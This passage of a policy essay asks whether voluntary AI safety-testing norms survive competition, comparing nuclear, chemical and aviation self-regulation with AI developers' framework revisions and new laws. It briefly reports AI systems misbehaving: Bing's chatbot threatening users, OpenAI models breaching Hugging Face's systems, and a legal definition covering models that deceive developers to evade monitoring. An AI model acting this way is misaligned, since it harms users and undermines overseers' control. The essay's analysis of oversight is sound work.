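Third-party certification made little measurable difference to accidents or emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared members and non-members at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* reports the same for emissions at 821 plants. Having an outsider confirm that a company has the right procedures may not change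 how much it pollutes, which is discouraging for people who hope that outside auditors will fix AI testing.

### Nuclear companies inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Nine months later the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at every plant. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the risk that a bad accident at the worst-run plant could ruin all the companies.

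The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it worked in about 2010. A team of around 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry, though never from the company under inspection. The team spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two reviewing its findings. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5.

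Once a year, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and showed them the grades for every site. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The industry's insurer could also see the grades, and it charged well-rated plants less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried. If inspectors found serious problems, INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, which could close the plant.

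INPO kept the grades secret from the public, so a norm can apparently last without publication if the people who see the results have power over the company. AI developers' peers and insurers don't get private reports of this kind, which makes published system cards more important.

INPO's best-known case, the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, shows both INPO's strength and its limits. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history of the case in a letter that Austin (1988) forwarded to the NRC for the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. Inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984. A year later they put the plant in the lowest category, and Pate warned the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The plant kept running until March 1987, when the NRC shut it down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Some had also played video games in the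 control room.

The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. Pate's letter suggests that INPO deserves less credit, because the reports came from six engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. They went to the NRC after the company's managers failed to act. INPO had spotted the underlying problem more than two years earlier but could not make the company fix it. INPO's influence grew afterwards, when it criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs, and other companies noticed.

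American reactors became safer over the following decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns, but nobody can say how much INPO contributed, because the accident also changed government regulation. There were also later lapses. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, argued that INPO's standards are stricter than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the legal minimum must have fallen below INPO's standards first, and effective enforcement by INPO would have made the company correct the decline in time. That did not happen at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which came close to a serious accident.

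King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, explain that INPO did better than Responsible Care because it had fewer members, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC was what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". GAO, which audits government agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections.

When regulators have stepped back, the results have been worse. The National Commission describes how in 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

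### Boeing checks its own aircraft

Boeing had to test the 737 MAX because an airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. But the FAA had long authorised manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf.

Boeing was in a hurry because its rival Airbus had announced a more efficient aircraft. It put larger engines on the existing 737, which was quicker than designing a new plane and spared airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Barkett and colleagues recount that during development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346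 people died.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that it had still led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. Boeing had withheld key information about the system, according to Claims Journal's (2020) report on the inspector general's findings. In 2016, a Boeing employee who worked on the FAA's behalf raised concerns inside the company but didn't pass them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of a congressional investigation. FAA managers also overruled some of their own engineers.

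A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. The congressional investigators called it "inconceivable and inexcusable" that Boeing had not shared this result, but acknowledged that no rule required it to. The case is especially relevant to AI because a legal duty to test did not ensure that the regulator saw an important result.

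Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers' safety frameworks to this kind of self-certification. The comparison is fair, and in one respect generous to AI developers, because Boeing had to meet standards that others had written. But delegation had worked well in aviation for decades, so the 737 MAX is better evidence that delegation can decay than that it always fails.

### How fast do norms decline?

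Some norms collapse, while others wear away slowly through the normalisation of deviance. This process also happens outside space flight. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found signs of it in every industry.

How fast a norm erodes probably depends on how visible the breaches are. If everyone can see that a leading member has broken a rule and got away with it, the others have an immediate reason to stop complying, as players in Bicchieri's experiments suddenly stop cooperating. If breaches are hidden, rivals can't react to them, and each company can lower its standards at its own pace while the norm looks intact from outside. King and Lenox feared this would happen in Responsible Care, and called the code a potential "smoke screen" because it made careful and careless companies look alike.

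Safety norms can also weaken as people forget the accidents that prompted them. After the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, oil companies promised to spend heavily on research into cleaning up spills, but the National Commission found that they soon let those promises lapse as memories of the accident faded. INPO's yearly meeting may have helped prevent this, since chief executives had to face the grades every year whether or not there had been an accident.

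For AI testing, this suggests that the less visible parts of the norm will decline slowly and the public parts quickly. Outsiders notice within hours if a leading developer releases a model without a system card, but they may never learn that a model's testers had five days instead of ten.

### What the lasting norms had in common

| Case | Who could see a breach | Who could punish one | What happened |
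|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Other scientists, if anyone published | Peers at first, then the main funder | It held for seven months, and funding rules replaced it |
| Responsible Care | Mostly the company itself | The trade association, which did not use its power to expel | Pollution fell no faster among members, but accidents may have |
| INPO | Inspectors from across the industry | Other chief executives, the insurer and the regulator | It has lasted since 1979, with some serious lapses |
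| 737 MAX | Boeing's staff, and the FAA in part | The FAA | Everyone followed the process and two planes crashed |

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Oversight in three industries fell short of this. The FAA could ground an aircraft but was badly informed about MCAS. INPO had too little power to change Peach Bottom in 1985, although it was well informed about the plant. Responsible Care's certifiers were outsiders, but a company could apparently satisfy them without polluting less.

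Frontier AI developers meet this condition only in part. Outside testers find real faults, but they often have only days with a model, while INPO's inspectors had five or six weeks for each site and the right to return. INPO had about 400 employees and a member-funded budget of $99 million in 2010, and it matched the industry's salaries to hire people as expert as those they inspected. No private AI tester has comparable power over the companies it tests. A developer that gets a poor result doesn't face higher insurance premiums or have to explain itself to rival chief executives.

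Voluntary norms are easier to sustain among a small number of companies, and only a handful build the most capable AI models. That is fewer than the 26 that ran nuclear plants and far fewer than the chemical association's members. But the nuclear companies' group included everyone who could cause a nuclear accident, while a testing norm among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google leaves out several developers of strong open-weight models.

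AI compares least favorably with other fields on competition. American electricity companies mostly served their own regions at prices that regulators approved, so a company that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they are more like Boeing when it was trying to catch up with Airbus.

A shared fear of disaster is harder to judge. Askell and colleagues say that shared losses, among other things, make cooperation easier, and nuclear companies had seen at Three Mile Island what those losses might look like. Many AI developers say they fear a catastrophe, but no accident has yet threatened their whole industry. INPO and Responsible Care were both created after such accidents. The biologists are the encouraging exception, because they acted before anyone had been hurt.

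AI developers who wanted to copy INPO would face some of the obstacles that the National Commission saw in the oil industry. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, whereas oil companies use varied and changing technology. Oil companies also worry that inspectors will reveal their secrets to competitors and that joint safety rules could break competition law. These obstacles all apply to AI, perhaps more strongly.

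### Erosion or good sense?

A norm that gets weaker hasn't necessarily failed. Keeping the NIH's guidelines as strict after the danger turned out to be small would have wasted effort. Responsible Care's requirements also became less distinctive for a harmless reason: the law came to require many of the same things.

The order of events helps to show whether a safety rule was relaxed for good reason or eroded. The NIH loosened its rules after the evidence about the danger had changed, whereas Boeing gave MCAS more power while under pressure to finish the aircraft, judging each change acceptable as it was made. It also matters who decides, and whether they would tighten the rules again if new evidence pointed to greater danger.

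By this standard, an AI developer does not erode the norm when it replaces a test with a better one, or when it skips an expensive trial that it has already run on a more capable model. Relaxing safeguards because a rival has released something dangerous is different, because the developer has learned about its competitor but not about whether its own model is safe.

AI developers will also find it harder than biologists did to get good evidence for relaxing their safety rules. Once biologists had shown that a particular kind of bacterium was safe to work with, it stayed safe. A reassuring test of one AI model is much weaker evidence that the next one is safe, because the next model may be able to do things the earlier one could not.

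## What did AI companies do when the pressure rose?

AI companies have competed hard since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so almost every safety lapse since then has happened under competitive pressure. This timing alone doesn't show that competition caused any of them. Better evidence would be a rival moving first, the company citing that rival as its reason, or the company promising to behave differently if it had no close rival.

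### Google and Microsoft respond to ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but let the public use it only in limited ways. CNBC reported that Google executives told staff in December that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because its reputation was at stake. By January, according to The New York Times, Google had created a faster review for AI products and was prepared to "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. It announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023 and began giving the public access on 21 March.

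The New York Times reported in April that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch of Bard because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The head of their group changed their assessment before senior executives considered it. The head told the newspaper that the changes had added to the risks listed, and that the executives had approved a limited experiment with warnings instead of a full release.

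Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, introduced a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February. Within days the chatbot had sent messages declaring love to a reporter and threatening other users, and Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that the only way to improve such a product was to let people use it.

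Neither company had promised much at this point. Google had pledged in its 2018 AI principles to test for safety, and both companies had welcomed, but not promised to follow, the recommendations that OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published in 2022. Neither had publicly committed to letting in outside testers or publishing results. Google did not keep to the last part of the norm, letting results affect the release. Its reviewers reported a problem, and the company went ahead with a limited launch.

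In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses "ethics suppression" to describe a company keeping its review teams and principles while they lose influence over decisions. This happens because reviewers have less time, can only advise, or share responsibility with so many other departments that nobody can stop a launch. It differs from ethics washing, where a company adopts principles mainly for show. Frimpong compared Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta using public documents and reports of internal disputes. This method can show that competition and weaker oversight occurred together, but not that one caused the other.

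The order of events is stronger evidence in Google's case. Google held back a working chatbot, then released one less than four months after a rival did. Microsoft, by contrast, hoped to take search users from Google, so it was responding to an opportunity more than a threat and might have launched early whatever its rivals did.

### Three models without system cards

By 2025, Google and OpenAI had promised the White House that they would publish a safety report with each significant new model, and both had signed the Seoul commitments, as had xAI. Between March and July of that year, each of the three companies released a model without a system card.

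Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025. It called the release experimental and said that fuller documentation would come later. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a longer one in late April. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from May, also criticised Google's safety report as thin and weeks late. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

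OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and so would not get a system card. This defence fits the wording of the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful overall than any already released. But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than the model many customers were using, and they could connect it to their own software straight away. A month later OpenAI published a web page of safety test results, including those for GPT-4.1.

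xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and gave no public account of its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company by name, and one of them called the release reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card about six weeks after the launch.

In all three cases, the company did not keep the publication part of the norm. Without a card, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept the other parts.

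The responses are fairly good evidence that a norm existed. Finnemore and Sikkink's test is whether people who break a norm explain themselves, and each company or its adviser did. Rivals' staff also condemned xAI in public, which suggests the kind of expectation that Bicchieri thinks a norm depends on. All three companies eventually published something. But two of the explanations, "experimental" and "not a frontier model", are labels that a developer applies to its own product. If such a label is enough to excuse a company from publishing, the company can decide when the norm applies.

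There is little evidence that competition caused these lapses. None of the three companies cited a rival. A system card mostly reports tests that a developer should already have finished, so writing one need not delay a launch much. Haste could explain why Google's card was late, but not why OpenAI planned never to write one.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its most important promise, which was in its Responsible Scaling Policy and tied test results to a possible pause. It had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

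The company had already loosened the policy before then. In the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it records that in October 2024 it stopped treating early signs of self-replication as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. They would now prompt more testing instead. It also extended the gap between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made staff put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Some of this looks like learning. The 2026 revision, version 3.0, went much further:

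| | Before | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a dangerous model | Pause or delay, unless competitors were not taking equivalent precautions | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Theft of a model by a foreign state | Stronger protection required at higher danger levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A model able to replace an entry-level researcher would require a written case that the risks were acceptable | The threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress into one, and the written case is only a recommendation |
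| Public reporting | A system card with each model | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but did not weaken any already in place. The new Risk Reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and explain why the company thinks it should go ahead. Anthropic also publishes a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals and grades itself on them.

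So the fifth part of the norm gave way, while the second arguably grew. Outside scrutiny grew less than it might seem. Anthropic said it would work towards regular outside review, but it requires one only when a Risk Report both covers extremely capable models and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one careful company could make the world less safe by pausing alone. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

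Anthropic also found that tests gave less decisive answers than it had expected in 2023. It had planned to show that a model had crossed a clear danger threshold and use that evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. But when its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. If a company stopped development because of evidence this ambiguous, it might not persuade anyone else to act.

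Two other problems limited what Anthropic could do alone. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards growth and competitiveness. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later models also looked unachievable. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

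Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop developing models for years if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He said this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions, but he wished it were not in that position.

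When test results bind a company, it has a reason to avoid finding bad ones, and that reason grows with the consequences. Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's job, for example, rested largely on a survey of the company's own staff. Less than three weeks after releasing the model, Anthropic removed that threshold from its policy. Karnofsky had been pushing for the policy rewrite for about a year, so Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason for it. But the change meant that Anthropic didn't have to make the same judgement about its next model.

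Having independent reviewers judge the results would also relieve the pressure. Anthropic says no established organisations do this kind of review yet. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations, for instance by committing to work with them.

### Was competition the cause?

Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to ease its AI safety restrictions reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

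A company may blame its rivals for something it wanted to do anyway, so an appendix to the new policy is better evidence. Anthropic sets out there what it would do with a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay the model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
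- If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.
- If some competitors are careless, it makes no promise to delay.

By its own account, Anthropic would wait if it had no close rivals, or if all of them were careful. This is close to Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, which people follow only if enough others do.

Karnofsky describes the change differently, saying he was mainly correcting design flaws. He says that neither a sudden rise in risk nor new pessimism about regulation prompted it, and that he had never thought a careful company should slow down alone. But the main flaw he describes is that the promise was too burdensome to keep, and much of the burden came from rivals carrying on. Competition explains less of the problem with the security requirements, which no company could have met quickly, however much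 it spent.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* raises another possible cause of the revision, which appeared while the Pentagon was pressuring Anthropic over the military use of its models. That pressure may have affected the timing, but it can't explain why Karnofsky had wanted the change for a year. The new policy also doesn't address the terms on which armed forces can use Claude.

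Competition probably caused this change, with weak regulation and poor tests making the pressure harder to resist. No rival had yet released the kind of dangerous, unprotected model that Anthropic feared, so the company was reacting to what it expected rivals to do. Such expectations can weaken a norm before anyone else has broken it.

### The critics

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to Anthropic's willingness to change the old one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust and points out that Karnofsky, who called the original commitments a mistake, did not work at Anthropic when it made them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic's employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to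 it.

Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he concedes that readers could easily think the company had bound itself to it, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The concession matters because the impression may have helped persuade people to take jobs at Anthropic or argue against stricter laws.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's scaling policy. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. The question is fair because predictions of failure are easy to remember afterwards.

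Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting. But he told TIME that a more flexible policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which each small step seems reasonable.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but came to see it more positively. They describe three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and actually pause, keep the promise and use its escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the third because they had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and because the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. Still, they worried that other companies would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency.

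Karnofsky was asked whether Anthropic should have waited until the last moment to change its requirements, in case it managed to meet the old ones. He thought waiting would have set a worse example by teaching other companies that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. His argument is persuasive as a case for honesty, but the old promise might still have been useful even if Anthropic was likely to break it. Williams and Freund note that openly breaking a promise to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas a company that publishes a worrying report and carries on may attract neither.

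### The statement before the share sale

The dispute returned on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks runs, organised an open letter called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It said that Anthropic warned of the dangers of self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and used its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company".

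The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) challenges the company's safety branding. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the centre's charges included that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. On the lobbying charge, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. He found it stronger in some ways than the federal bill it was based on and weaker in others, and thought it might be no better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law.

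The signatories include people who rarely agree, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fears AI will cause human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. That breadth makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint, but the signatories probably object to different things. Some also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Hendrycks has advised it.

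Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, also signed. A few months earlier, their institute's index had ranked Anthropic first for safety among nine developers. These positions are compatible because a company can be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe. According to the statement, Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but it singles out Anthropic because of how the company presents itself.

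The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened" its safety pledges. The word "quietly" is unfair about the pause, since Anthropic announced the new policy and Karnofsky defended it at length. It is fairer about some smaller changes in the same document, which the company never mentioned.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. By then Anthropic had raised more than $81 billion in the largest share sale ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nobody knows how much it would have raised if it had kept the old policy, or if the critics had stayed silent, but investors clearly did not see the broken promise as a reason to stay away. If companies follow the norm partly because they fear the penalty for breaking it, this example gives them less reason to follow it.

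### Changes that companies don't announce

A company can also weaken its commitments without anyone noticing. In the September 2026 study of safety frameworks, Zhu measured how often this happens. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven of the twelve had published at least two versions that could be compared. Zhu matched 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

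Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation would learn of the change.

Suppose a developer used to promise that outsiders "will" test each model and now writes that they "may". If it explains that outside testing has become optional, it has announced the change. If it says only that it has updated its approach to outside testing, the change is partly announced, because readers know where to look but not what changed. If it doesn't mention any change to outside testing, the change is silent. Zhu's strict measure counts both partly announced and silent changes as unidentified, while the lenient measure counts only silent ones.

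Companies published some explanation for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies failed to identify 252 (64%) on the strict measure and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. xAI explained none of its four revisions, so it has no rate.

Seven of the eight explained revisions are shown here. The eighth is by the South Korean company Naver, whose first version is now publicly available only as an English summary.

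| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New | Unidentified (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |

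Overall, 75% of the changes weakened, removed or moved an existing commitment. No single developer accounts for this, since the share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company is left out. Companies were also less likely to identify these changes than the ones that strengthened a commitment.

Some of the individual changes matter for testing. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for instance to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It dropped the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. In the next version of its policy, it left this to its own discretion and did not mention the change in its twelve-item list of revisions.

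Anthropic did not publish a redline, a copy that marks every edit, for version 3.0, its largest revision. It usually publishes one, and it did so for each of the next three revisions, according to its own list. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped commitments that applied regardless of what its rivals did, but it did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes. For example, it did not say that it would no longer keep a list of capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards.

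### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu used Claude for the first round of matching commitments and classifying changes, then personally reviewed 244 of the 710 and accepted the rest after spot-checking 45 of them, which led to one correction. Later checks by more Claude models, but no second person, led Zhu to change more codes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was one of the companies studied, although the results don't obviously favour it.

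The AI coders agreed well about whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but much less about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty and scored about 0.6 for agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They had little trouble telling silent changes from the rest, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Their strict rates in that sample were three to six percentage points lower than Zhu's.

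The rates also depend on how finely a document is divided. They fell to 49% and 20% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments. Each material change counts equally, so dropping a minor procedure weighs as much as dropping a promise to pause. There is no comparable figure for banks or drug companies, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high.

Zhu does not infer that companies hid the changes on purpose. People who write summaries may miss many changes because they focus on the main themes of a revision, but that would not explain why they miss more of the unfavourable ones. Zhu thinks the pattern fits organisations that describe what they have added more readily than what they have loosened, perhaps because staff are proud of the new parts.

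The study can't show whether competition prompted the changes. The 2026 revisions lean slightly less towards weakening than the earlier ones, which suggests that Anthropic's February revision didn't start a rush to loosen frameworks. This is weak evidence, because there were so few revisions and companies may not have had time to react.

### When the norm held

Two of the 2026 revisions, Google DeepMind's and Meta's, strengthened more commitments than they weakened, though Meta's did so by a narrow margin. Meta also added 57 new commitments, and in the same year it named eight outside testers for a single model. Anthropic promised to try to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost. This is the reverse of a marginal-risk clause, since it lets a competitor's conduct raise a company's standards as well as lower them.

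Anthropic's promise about biological and chemical weapons is the best-documented case of a company keeping a demanding commitment. It switched on its Level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Karnofsky's unusually detailed account, researchers had prioritized building the classifiers that block dangerous exchanges largely because the policy required strong protection against jailbreaks. Other staff then had to keep the classifiers running cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure that companies selling access to Claude ran the same filters.

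Many of these people had other priorities, and some had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the policy. He is an insider describing his own project, but he is frank about its failures. He says, for instance, that staff disagreed about whether the security standard required Anthropic to stop its own skilled employees from stealing a model. He also worries that protecting the models' weights drew effort away from more ordinary security.

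In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its Level 4 before it trained a model that needed Level 3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company had dropped this commitment by the time Opus 4 appeared.

Other developers have also let test results affect a release. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and Meta added protections to Muse Spark, although both had rivals that were free to release their own models.

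These cases also suggest that companies will accept modest costs and short delays for safety, but not long delays. Anthropic said it could run its Level 3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, and Astra's delay lasted weeks. Keeping the promise that Anthropic abandoned might have delayed the company by years. Karnofsky, who spent much of this period trying to make such policies work, wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

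## Can governments keep the norm in place?

Karnofsky doubted that any frontier company would slow down much by itself, and thought the risk could not become low unless governments made every company follow the same rules. By December 2026 several governments had rules for frontier models. Some of these rules require developers to run tests, while others only require them to report the tests they have chosen to run, or to publish a policy and follow it.

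### What California requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first US law on frontier AI safety. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must:

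- publish a safety framework, and comply with it;
- publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, with the results, by the time it releases a new frontier model;
- disclose how far outside testers were involved;
- send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from internal deployment, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

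California's law requires no particular test. A developer must carry out whatever assessments it promised in its own framework, against thresholds it set itself. If no outsider tested the model, the company can report that and still comply. It can also release a model that did badly in testing, unless its framework rules that out. The law therefore requires large developers to publish results, which is the second part of the norm, and mostly leaves the other parts to them.

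The law also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that the law should also require a list of the changes, because a justification only gives the reasons for them.

The law's definitions matter as much as the duties it imposes. For example, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger under the law because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. This exemption is narrower than the marginal-risk clauses in several companies' frameworks, though the law doesn't stop a company from keeping such a clause.

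The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. The definition also covers catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so the law probably did not require a report unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in that way.

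Some of these limits came out of negotiation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed assessments of internal use from the public reports. The law firm Steptoe says earlier proposals would also have required outside audits.

### New York follows California

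New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the amended text, which has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53 and repeats many of its sentences.

New York's law requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours, while California's allows 15 days. The developer must also describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, whereas California's law requires it to describe only how it approaches them. Large developers in New York also have to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay the office's costs, so the state will have staff whose job is to read what the companies send. California's law gives a similar job to an emergency office that has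 many other duties.

New York's lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that earlier drafts included third-party audits and protection for whistleblowers, but the final act has neither. California protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. That protection could matter a good deal, because an outsider who reads only a summary is unlikely to notice that a company left something out.

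### Europe and China require tests

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires more. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

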